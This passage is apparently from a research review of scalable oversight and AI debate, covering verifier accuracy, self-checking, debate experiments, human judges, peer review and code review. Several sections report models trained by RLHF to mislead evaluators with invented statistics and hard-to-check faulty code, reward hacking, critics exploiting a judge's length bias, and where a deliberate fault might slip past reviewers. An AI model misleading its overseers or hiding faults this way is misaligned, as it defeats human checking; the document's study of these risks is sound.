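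Replacing a weak verifier with a better one helped least on hard questions and with strong generators, which are the cases that matter most for debate. On hard mathematics questions, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%, however good the verifier was at solving problems. With a strong generator, GPT-4o's verdicts were hardly more useful than those of the small Qwen2.5-7B, and neither model's verdicts were much use. These models are now old, and questions that were hard for them may be easy for current ones. But the finding concerns difficulty relative to the models tested, so it could recur on questions that are hard for newer models.

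Zhou and colleagues also tried two Qwen3 models that reason at length before giving a verdict. These verifiers caught more errors on easier questions. Their error detection still fell as generators improved, but less steeply.

### Checking across model families

If strong models' mistakes are hard to catch in general, a copy of a model may be no worse at criticizing its answers than any other model. Lu and colleagues tested this by having models judge their own answers, those of other models in the same family, and those of models from other families. The 37 models ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Most comparisons used the 21 models with further training after the base stage, which came from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families. The nine benchmarks covered logic puzzles, sudoku, matrix multiplication, school and competition mathematics, common sense and academic knowledge.

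Verifier gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, somewhat larger when they checked answers from other models in their family, and largest when they checked answers from other families. The differences were greatest for the reasoning models, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, which gained almost nothing from judging themselves. Models that were better at solving problems accepted a larger share of wrong answers from themselves or their own family, and a slightly smaller share from other families.

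The comparison between self-checks and checks of other families is confounded by how hard the mistakes are to catch, so it can't by itself show that models favor their own reasoning. When a strong model judges itself, it has to find a strong generator's mistakes. When it judges other families, many of the answers come from small, weak models, whose mistakes are easier to catch. This could also explain why better solvers seem to become worse at self-checks, because the mistakes in their own answers change as they improve, while the pool of answers from other families stays almost the same.

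Lu and colleagues also measured similarity directly. They converted solutions to the same problems into vectors that represent their content and compared the vectors for 12 of the smaller models. The more alike two models' solutions were, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted. Across families, gains were also lower when the solutions were more similar. A second measure, based on the probability the verifier assigned to the other model's text, gave the same result across families. Within families, the verifier still accepted more wrong answers as similarity rose, but the gains did not fall.

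*Verification Mirage* (2026) provides a cleaner test, using medical image questions. Six models judged wrong answers from all six without being told which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each verifier was overall and how convincing each generator's mistakes were, verifiers were still more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves. At least for these models, some of the self-checking penalty is therefore real and does not depend on telling the model that the answer is its own.

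Lu and colleagues define model families loosely. Their "DeepSeek" models are Qwen models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, and the study counts a base model and its further-trained version as different families. If shared origins make errors harder to catch, these labels would make the benefit of an unrelated verifier look smaller than it is.

Gains were also higher on competition and school mathematics, sudoku and 3-SAT than on general knowledge, common sense, graduate-level science or matrix multiplication. A sudoku solution is quick to check, but a model would usually check a matrix product by computing it again. Outside verifiers helped more on tasks that were easier to solve, but self-checks showed no such relation. Both results are unfavourable for debate, which is meant for questions that are hard to solve, often in areas such as science where specialised knowledge matters.

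### Do reasoning models already check themselves?

Lu and colleagues suspect that reasoning models already check their answers while writing them. A second check would then repeat the first and tend to miss the same mistakes. To test this, they searched the models' solutions for phrases such as "wait", "let me check" and "that's wrong". At least one appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

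The contrast fits the explanation, but it compares only four model families, which also differ in accuracy. More accurate models have less to gain and make mistakes that are harder to catch, whether or not they write "wait". Counting phrases is also weak evidence of whether the checks found anything.

Another of Lu and colleagues' results suggests a different cause. Reasoning training made the base models in both Qwen families accept more of their own wrong answers and gain less from self-checks. But Qwen2.5 almost never used the checking phrases even after this training, so there was no sign that it had started checking as it worked. Such checking might still explain part of Qwen3's larger loss, as might its larger average improvement in problem-solving (35.4%, compared with 8.2% for Qwen2.5).

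Even a model that stops to check its work in nearly every solution, writing "wait" as it does so, may still miss errors it could learn to notice. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes training small models to judge solutions. They became much better at judging their own work and could also judge other models' work. They were also better at noticing and correcting errors when they had to continue from partly corrupted reasoning, and the paper suggests that the training reduces "fake" checks that accomplish nothing.

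Newer reasoning models do judge answers more accurately than they produce them on some tasks. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples. The models solved 60 to 74% of the problems but judged answers correctly 76 to 91% of the time, so filtering by their verdicts would improve the answers.

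The tasks may explain much of the disagreement with Lu and colleagues. A model can test a proposed puzzle rule against the examples, or a program against an input it makes up, without solving the problem again. Lu and colleagues also cut off outputs at 8,192 tokens (short pieces of text) and discarded those without a final answer, which may have removed some of the hard problems where a second look would have helped a reasoning model most. The conclusion that reasoning models cannot check themselves is therefore too strong, though it may hold for the smaller models on the benchmarks Lu and colleagues used.

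### Shared errors and debates between copies

A developer worried about shared blind spots could use another company's model as the critic. How much this helps depends on how different the two models' mistakes are, and several studies suggest that strong models make similar ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they choose the same wrong option more often if they share a developer or a base architecture, but also if both are accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes grow more similar as their abilities improve, even after adjusting for the agreement that comes from being right more often. Harder questions explained little of this trend.

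*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. This is weaker evidence of shared blind spots than it looks, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, which raises the correlation even if they reasoned independently. But unlikely events would raise the correlation among people too, so the lower human figure suggests that such events don't fully explain the models' correlation, provided that the people were forecasting comparable questions.

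Models from different developers still differ enough to be useful. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) compares letting a model judge its own candidate answers with choosing among them by the agreement of models from other families. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the generator, agreement did better on all seven benchmarks. It also remained a useful signal when the panel consisted of Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2-Thinking. But a panel uses several opinions and the self-check only one, so the result combines the benefit of different training with the benefit of more opinions. Agreement also doesn't identify a specific flaw for a debate judge to check.

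Different models may not be equally able debaters, as two copies of the same model automatically are. A developer would have to weigh that disadvantage against the mistakes that two copies are both likely to overlook.

However, a model checking an answer is in a different position from the copy that wrote it. *VeriHarness* (2026), which deals with checking long tasks, lists several reasons why a model might catch its own errors without any change to its weights. Several attempts at the same task may give different values, revealing a discrepancy that a single attempt would not. The checker can also concentrate on one claim, look it up or recompute it, and follow a checklist drawn from past failures. A critic in a debate has most of these advantages. They help most with slips and omissions, and less when the model has learned something false and the checker has no outside source to consult.

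Telling a copy to attack the answer might also counteract its tendency to approve, but it could make the copy reject correct answers. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that small models can detect the vast majority of errors in proofs when given a varied set of prompts designed to find errors. The same prompts led them to reject up to 37.3% of the correct proofs, and in a debate each of those rejections would be a false claim of error.

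### When a better critic helped the judge

Elasky and colleagues used their measurements to test whether a larger gap makes debate more useful. In their debates, a model proposed an answer, a second instance of the same model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The judge could see the whole problem, so the debaters had no hidden information to reveal. The baseline was consultancy, in which the proposer argued for its answer and no critic replied. The score averaged the judge's F1 on right answers with its F1 on wrong ones, so a judge could not score well by approving every answer.

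| Debaters and judge | Solved alone (debater / judge) | Change in judge's score with debate | Judge did its own checking (consultancy / debate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, programming | 74% / 65% | +7.3 to +14.0 points | 99% / 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, programming | 68% / 59% | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, programming | 65% / 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% / 53% |
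| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 63% / 13% | +14.0 points | 88% / 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5, puzzles | 61% / 29% | +15.7 points | 100% / 100% |

All five debater models judged answers better than they produced them, but debate helped in only three pairings. In those three, the critic was clearly better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and debate raised the judge's score to within three points of the critic's. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, so the judge had nothing to gain from listening to the critic.

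The judges' behavior also differed. The last column of the table gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had worked through the problem itself, based on a review of transcripts. In the two pairings without a benefit, judges did this less often after a critic had spoken, and often treated the critic's view as testimony to summarise. Because both differences appeared in the same two pairings, we can't tell from only five pairings which matters more, or whether both simply reflect weaker models.

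The Gemini result gives some support to the third condition of debate, that a judge can check a stated flaw even when it could not have answered the question itself. Gemini 3 Flash solved only an eighth of the puzzles alone, but it could use objections such as "the proposed rule fails on one of the grids." Across the three successful pairings, debate reduced judges' acceptance rate for wrong answers by 7 to 10 points. Almost all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds changed few verdicts. When critics erred, they mostly approved wrong answers, as expected if copies of a model share blind spots.

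These experiments did not test an adversarial critic. The critic was free to agree with the proposer, both could be right, and neither was trained. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) did train the debaters. One Gemini 2.5 Flash model learned both to solve competition mathematics problems and to attack its own solutions, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite decided the reward. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% for training on the true answers. The critic therefore helped the judge even though it had the same blind spots as the solver and training rewarded the solver for getting its answers past the judge.

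The critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favored length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also kept the critic from explaining complicated objections. Kenton and colleagues describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the critic learned to win with spurious critiques. They note that the model in that experiment could already solve most of the problems before training. This may have contributed to the spurious critiques, since a critic has few real flaws to report when most solutions are correct.

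These results suggest that the generation-verification gap is a poor guide to where debate helps. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), an earlier study led by Kenton, included mathematics, coding and logic, where models often judge better than they answer. Elasky and colleagues report that debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on those tasks than in experiments where the debaters could quote a text hidden from the judge. The size of that advantage also depends on how consultancy is set up. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that consultancy does worse than debate in studies that make the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, two model judges started out about equally accurate and then read debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2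 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance. The paper does not compare the debaters' verdicts with the judges', so it can't show whether the critic's lead explains the difference. Elasky and colleagues did make that comparison. A developer who had looked only at the generation-verification gap would have expected debate to help all five of their judges.

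## People as judges

Debate works only if people can judge answers better than they can produce them, even when the answers are written to persuade.

### Judging an answer, then judging the judgement

A long proof may be hard to check, but a reader who sees an objection to one step knows where to look, and a reply to the objection may narrow the question further. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether each round of criticism is easier to judge than the one before. Their 32 participants had bachelor's degrees, and most had worked full-time labelling data. Each of the five tasks had 64 multiple-choice questions, mainly from Chinese university entrance, English and civil service exams.

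Participants at the first level answered the questions. Those at the second level each read two of these answers with their working, wrote an assessment and gave their own answer. Those at the third level each read two answers and two assessments before answering. The team assigned people to levels at random and allowed up to 20 minutes per question at each level. A "critique" in this paper is therefore a new answer from someone who has seen two earlier attempts, and it doesn't have to name a flaw.

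The table shows accuracy and average time in minutes at each level. The last two columns show majority votes among first-level and second-level participants, with the same total effort as one third-level answer and the work it draws on.

| Task | First level | Second level | Third level | First-level vote | Second-level vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% (18.4) | 58.1% (17.0) | 60.9% (15.8) | 55.8% | 60.8% |
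| Chinese reading | 71.6% (17.8) | 78.7% (13.9) | 84.4% (10.3) | 79.7% | 84.4% |
| School mathematics | 66.3% (14.6) | 82.5% (14.6) | 90.6% (15.5) | 81.8% | 86.6% |
| Civil service reasoning | 69.7% (16.3) | 84.4% (15.5) | 85.9% (12.6) | 83.6% | 84.9% |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0% (16.7) | 75.0% (16.0) | 79.7% (15.0) | 78.1% | 77.1% |

Accuracy rose at every level, and on four of the five tasks people also got faster, although they had more to read. But a third-level participant benefits from four other people's work, so much of the rise could come from pooling effort. Comparisons with votes correct for this. Second-level votes were more accurate than first-level votes by about five points on three tasks and by one point on civil service reasoning, but one point less accurate on the visual puzzles. The third level's lead over the second-level vote ranged from zero to four points and averaged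 1.6, or about one question in 64.

These people judged somewhat better than they answered, but the evidence that judging a critique is even easier comes more from the time it took than from accuracy. The team also tried a fourth level, which reached 67.2% accuracy on English reading and 93.8% on mathematics. Those scores were 4.2 and 2.6 points higher than third-level votes at equal effort, again a difference of two or three questions.

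The design also can't separate checking an answer from solving the question. Participants answered the original question at every level, so a person at the third level may have ignored the assessments and worked out the answer with the help of the earlier attempts. Debate is supposed to work even when the judge can't do this.

A second experiment came closer to this situation by using questions that were too hard for most participants. Working alone, they got 43.8% right on difficult mathematics questions and 34.4% on an English test for language students. The model Qwen2.5-72B got 63.3% and 65.6%. After reading two of the model's answers to each question, participants got 68.8% and 67.2%, slightly better than the model. When they read answers from a smaller Qwen model instead, they beat that model by seven points on both tests.

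This is direct, if modest, support for debate's third condition, that a weaker judge can check what a stronger party says. The extra rounds of criticism contributed less. Participants' accuracy rose in three of four cases when they also read the model's assessments of its own answers, but fell in three of four when they read a further round. The researchers had removed questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, so people often had two conflicting answers to choose between. They would not have that warning if a model were consistently wrong.

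### Two committees, one paper

Research papers, unlike exam questions, have no answer key, and a debate about a research plan would call for the kind of verdict that peer reviewers give. In 2014 and again in 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues report the 2021 experiment in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (2023).

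In 2014, the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%. In 2021 they disagreed about 203 of 882, or 23.0%. Two committees that accept papers at random, each with probability a, would disagree at this rate:

chance disagreement = 2a(1 − a)

At the 2021 acceptance rate of 22.7%, two committees choosing at random would disagree on 35.1% of papers. The actual committees did better than chance, but they were closer to chance than to full agreement. In both years, each committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. They agreed least about which papers were best. In 2021 one committee chose 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists.

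If every paper has a correct decision, one of the committees must be wrong whenever they disagree, so their average error rate in 2021 was at least 11.5%. It could be much higher, because mistakes that both committees make don't show up as disagreements. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees choosing papers by counting references would agree perfectly and still be wrong.

Many papers, however, may have no correct decision. Cortes and Lawrence split each 2014 review score into three parts: one shared by all the paper's reviewers, one for the reviewer's general leniency, and one for that reviewer's own opinion of the paper. Once they removed leniency, individual opinion accounted for half of the remaining variation. A debate judge with equally personal standards would reward debaters partly for guessing the judge's taste.

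Debate could still help if the committees disagreed because one had found flaws that the other had missed. This was true of some disagreements. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewers, mentioned incorrect proofs, faulty methods and overlooked earlier work. But when Beygelzimer and colleagues showed area chairs and their seniors the other committee's reviews and asked about the disputed papers, they called the paper borderline in 48% of responses, stood by their own committee's decision in 45%, and said the other committee had been right in only 7%. The organisers rejected, for fatal flaws, four papers that one committee had accepted, and in two more cases the committees could not agree whether a flaw was fatal.

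Reading the opposing case seldom changed these experts' minds. However, they had already committed to a decision, and a debate judge who starts undecided may be easier to persuade. The feedback also covered only 99 of the 203 papers.

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence compared papers' review scores with their citations. They found no correlation for accepted papers and a weak one (0.22) for the 680 rejected papers they could trace, and concluded that reviewers identify poor papers better than good ones. This result is more encouraging for debate, which asks the judge to recognise flaws rather than excellence. But citations measure influence, not soundness, and scores probably vary less among accepted papers, which would weaken any correlation. Neither experiment measured how well the reviewers could have done the research themselves, so they show how reliable expert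 judgement is, but not whether experts judge research better than they produce it.

### Answers trained to win approval

The wrong answers in the exam experiments were honest mistakes. Jiaxin Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured what happens when training rewards answers for looking right, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. (Xueru Wen, who led the exam experiments, is a different researcher.) Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the ordinary training method that debate is meant to improve on.

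The experiments used two tasks. In the reading task, a model saw a passage of about 5,000 tokens and a question with two possible answers, chose one and argued for it. In the programming task, a model wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed every test in the benchmark. Both models had about 7 billion parameters.

Asking people to rate every output during training would have cost too much, so the team used substitutes for human approval. For the reading task, one reward model imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another learned from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare replies from two models. For the programming task, the team rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by writing two or three simple tests.

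Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after the training without knowing which was which. For reading, 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. For programming, ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes and could run the code. Evaluators earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
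|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. The false positive rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't come from a shift to harder questions. In the first row, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time after training. They would have done better to ignore the model's argument and guess between the two answers, which would have made them wrong about 50% of the time.

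Carelessness does not explain the results either. The programming evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The reward was at fault, since accuracy improved and the model's wrong answers misled people far less often when the team rewarded true correctness instead.

After training, the models' mistakes were harder to find. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might begin by defending one option and end by defending the other. Afterwards, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more plausible. In one case, made-up statistics about the economics of academic publishing persuaded an evaluator that a wrong answer was right. The trained model's faulty programs used fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators stopped trying to follow the logic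 and relied on three to five tests of their own, all of which the programs could pass. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, while the faulty program the model wrote before training passed 58.3%.

The models were small by current standards, and the time limits were tight. Someone with an hour to read the passage would presumably have caught more of the false arguments. But debate is for questions where the judge has too little time or knowledge to check everything, and three minutes with a long passage imitates that fairly well. The evaluators had no help, though, and Wen and colleagues did not test people of differing ability.

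### Persuasion that does not depend on accuracy

Current models are persuasive even without such training. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again.

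The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. They shifted people's ratings by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the models shifted ratings by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters remained less persuasive even after practising against the model that had beaten them. In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give part of a £1 payment to charity.

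A large advantage over human persuaders need not harm a debate between two equally persuasive models, but the reason for the advantage is more worrying. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how much people changed their views than the number of accurate claims. People also seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false, since the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

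The format can limit how many claims the judge has to check. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the models write about as briefly and slowly as the human debaters, the average number of claims per conversation fell from 37 to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters. Kenton and colleagues' word limits on model critics served a similar purpose. Even in a shorter exchange, though, the judge has to recognise a false claim.

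These experiments do not provide a false positive rate, because they measured changes of opinion on policy questions that had no answer key. Nobody paid participants to work out which claims were true, either. Among people who returned five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but this matters little for debate, where the judge decides as soon as the argument ends.

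### Accidental errors and errors that win

The main objection to using ordinary gap measurements as evidence for debate is that a false positive rate averages over whatever mistakes a generator happens to make, while a dishonest debater can choose the mistake that the judge is most likely to miss.

Suppose a judge accepts 30% of wrong programs, about the rate in the programming task before training. Suppose also that a debater can write N different wrong programs, and that the judge's verdict on each is independent of the others. Then:

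chance that at least one would be accepted = 1 − (1 − 0.30)^N

If a judge accepts 30% of wrong programs and its errors are independent, the chance that it would accept at least one of ten wrong programs is 97%. A debater that could predict the judge perfectly would submit that program, raising the judge's false positive rate from 30% to 97%. Real debaters predict less well, and different wrong answers to one question often share a weakness, so the rate should fall somewhere in between. In Jiaxin Wen and colleagues' experiment, a crude imitation of human approval was enough to raise the rate to 47.9%.

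Even accidental errors can escape experts for years. Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map, was accepted for eleven years before another mathematician found the flaw. Someone who wanted to pass off a false proof would look for flaws that are as hard to find.

Wen and colleagues did not tell their models to mislead anyone, but training made misleading answers more common because they earned more reward. Detectors that work on deliberately planted flaws can fail on flaws that arise this way. An earlier team had found that a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, could almost perfectly spot faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to write them on a certain cue. When Wen and colleagues applied a similar probe to their own models, it did little better than guessing. Planted flaws may therefore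 be a poor substitute for flaws that emerge because training rewards them. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on CriticGPT's success with planted bugs, or on Leike's proposed test of critics, which also uses planted flaws.

Defenders of debate can reply that the evaluators in this experiment heard only one side. In a debate, an equally able opponent would look for the trick. If an argument quotes a sentence that isn't in the passage, the opponent can say so and the judge can search for it. If a program passes only simple tests, the opponent can supply an input that makes it fail, and the judge can run it. There is some evidence that such help works for people, since Saunders and colleagues' labellers found more deliberately hidden flaws when they could read a model's critiques. Xueru Wen and colleagues also describe the human debate experiments by Michael and colleagues as promising.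 Those experiments drew on the same collection of reading questions that Jiaxin Wen's team used.

This reply is convincing when the opponent can find the flaw and the judge can check it in one step. It is less convincing when the opponent suspects that a complicated program is wrong but can't find the flaw, a problem Barnes and Christiano encountered in their physics debates. The opponent is also rewarded for winning, so it may invent a flaw in a correct answer. If people notice false claims as rarely as they did in Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations, a second persuasive speaker could confuse them further.

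The disagreement is therefore about how often a judge can check a disputed claim without trusting either side. Jiaxin Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most work on helping human evaluators, including work on debate, had not tested its methods against misleading errors, and named Saunders and colleagues' study as an exception. A direct test would pit Wen and colleagues' trained models against an opponent trained just as hard, and measure whether the evaluators' false positive rate went back down.

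### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Experiments give people a fixed amount of time to judge answers and a reason to use it, but at work people decide how closely to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineers' productivity with AI, measured by pull requests merged per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues normally review before merging.

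By April 2026, AI was writing about 90% of pull requests. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5-fold. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that a person approved without comment stayed at around half.

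Even so, the usual signs of trouble hardly changed. The merge rate went from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues treat as essentially flat, and the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. These two rates can't establish that the reviewers' attention had never mattered much, or that AI reviewers had successfully replaced it.

Let p again be the share that is sound, and t and f the shares of sound and faulty changes that reviewers accept:

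merge rate = p·t + (1 − p)·f

A team with p = 0.90, t = 0.95 and f = 0.60 merges 91.5% of changes. If the share of changes that are sound falls from 90% to 80%, and reviewers accept 77.5% of faulty changes instead of 60%, the merge rate is still 91.5%, but the share of merged changes that are faulty rises from 6.6% to 16.9%. This example simplifies real review, in which people often repair a change before merging it, but the merge rate hides such a decline there too.

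Reverts come closer to measuring quality, because they count faults that somebody found after merging. But a fault leads to a revert only if someone notices it and chooses to undo the whole change. In the example, reverts would stay at about 2% of merged changes if the share of faults that lead to a revert fell from 30% to 12%. That could happen if fewer people read the code. The growing number of pull requests also lowers the revert rate. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use reached in April 2026, reverts per developer had risen 1.4-fold and total pull requests per developer 1.8-fold, so the share of reverts fell.

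He and colleagues also checked whether developers were more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next week or two, and found no significant difference. They read all this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which is reasonable, since many changes that broke the product would have been hard to miss. All three measures could miss slower damage, such as security holes, code that becomes harder to maintain, and faults that appear only in rare conditions. If a model deliberately inserted a fault meant to pass review, it would be one of these kinds.

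In the study, AI sharply reduced the effort of writing code, but people still needed time to review it. After the goal was announced, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. Even if people find a program easier to check than to write, they may fall behind a machine that writes programs faster than they can read them. A debate judge would read just the disputed line, which saves time only if the judge can trust that the rest doesn't need reading.

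The company was unusually keen on AI, and evidence from other projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most open-source pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds that, across 224 organisations, people reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no traces of AI. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically about eight points lower, but the difference disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors more equally. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) calculates a separate rate for each project, so that a few huge projects do not dominate, and finds that the typical project merges almost nothing without review.

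Projects that skip review seem to do so selectively. In *3100 Opinions*, projects merged 69% of AI agents' changes to tests without review, but only 25% of the agents' bug fixes. This is a sensible way to use limited attention when errors are accidental, but an opponent that knew the pattern would hide a deliberate fault in the tests.

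## Work without an answer key

Testing whether a model judges research plans or new mathematics better than it produces them requires a way to tell which work is good. Without an answer key, researchers usually have to rely on another judge. A positive gap may then mean that the model recognises good work, or only that it shares the other judge's preferences.

The measurement can err in either direction. Suppose a verifier picks the better of two essays with probability v, and the reference judge does so with probability r. If their mistakes are independent, they agree this often:

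agreement = v·r + (1 − v)·(1 − r)

If the verifier is right on 80% of pairs (v = 0.80), the reference judge is right on 75% (r = 0.75), and their errors are independent, they agree on only 65% of pairs, so the verifier looks worse than it is. But if both always prefer the longer essay, they agree on every pair and the verifier looks perfect. Since strong models tend to make similar mistakes, using a model as the reference judge is more likely to overstate the verifier's accuracy than to understate it.

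The problem is smallest where people can check the work piece by piece, as in a mathematical proof, and greatest in research, where people may not agree on what a good result looks like.

### Finding the wrong step in a proof

A proof can't be checked against a final number, but an expert can check each step. *Hard2Verify* uses such expert checks as a trustworthy reference. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to 80 recent math olympiad problems, most of which had no short final answer. Mathematicians marked the 1,860 steps of 200 solutions, counting a step as wrong if it lacked justification or depended on an earlier mistake.

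The marking took more than 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per solution, including several rounds of review, even though the mathematicians had the official solutions. Gemini wrote each solution in at most about 15 minutes, far less time than people needed to check it.

Next, 29 models marked the same steps. *Hard2Verify* reports each model's balanced accuracy and the harmonic mean of its success rates on correct and on flawed solutions. The table gives the two separate rates, calculated from these two figures, for six models. A model counts as locating the error if the first step it marked as wrong was also the first that the mathematicians marked as wrong.

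| Verifier | Correct solutions accepted | Flawed solutions rejected | Flawed solutions with the first error located |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 93.7% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.0% | 90.5% | 51.3% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 88.1% | 79.7% | 51.3% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 90.5% | 77.2% | 42.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.6% | 58.9% | 24.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97.6% | 16.5% | 3.8% |

The rates imply that only about 42 of the 200 solutions were entirely correct, so the first column is less certain than the other two.

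GPT-5 rejected nearly all the flawed solutions, but in more than a quarter of those rejections it put the first error in the wrong place. Gemini did so in more than two fifths of its rejections. In a debate, the models would have been right to attack these solutions but would have attacked the wrong step. Debate's second condition, that a model can state the flaw, therefore failed in these cases, on difficult, mostly open-ended work. The scoring in the last column is a little strict, because a model that misses the first error and marks a later step may still have found something the mathematicians counted as wrong, although a model that marks an earlier step is objecting to a sound one.

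The weakest verifiers accepted almost everything. Models that solve hard problems better also tend to verify better, and *Hard2Verify* suggests that checking such problems may require some ability to solve them. But it also finds that GPT-5, Gemini and Claude marked steps correctly more often than they wrote correct ones, and concludes that a verifier may not need to be as powerful as the generator. These conclusions are compatible if a verifier needs a fair amount of mathematical ability, but less than the generator has. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote only four fully correct solutions out of 72, yet rejected more than half of the flawed solutions it checked. A debate judge can therefore be weaker than the debaters, but probably not much weaker, at least without help from a critic.

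In one flawed solution, Gemini stated a general claim but proved it only for a single input. In another, Claude divided a problem into cases and left one out. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, accepted both as correct. A reader could confirm every line of Claude's solution and still not notice the missing case.

Longer reasoning helped the verifiers more than majority voting did. When gpt-oss-120B reasoned for longer, its harmonic average for marking steps rose from 61 to 75. Taking the majority of up to 16 quick judgements from the smaller gpt-oss-20B brought almost no improvement.

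### Training a verifier to report real faults

All these verifiers were general-purpose models or scoring models trained on easier mathematics. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier to check olympiad proofs. They report that models trained only to reach correct final answers often judge proofs with obvious logical errors to be valid, so there was no generation-verification gap to exploit for proofs in ordinary language. They aimed to create a gap and preserve it as the generator improved.

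Experts first scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The verifier read a proof, listed its faults and gave a score. Its reward depended on how close that score s′ was to the expert's score s:

score reward = 1 − |s′ − s|

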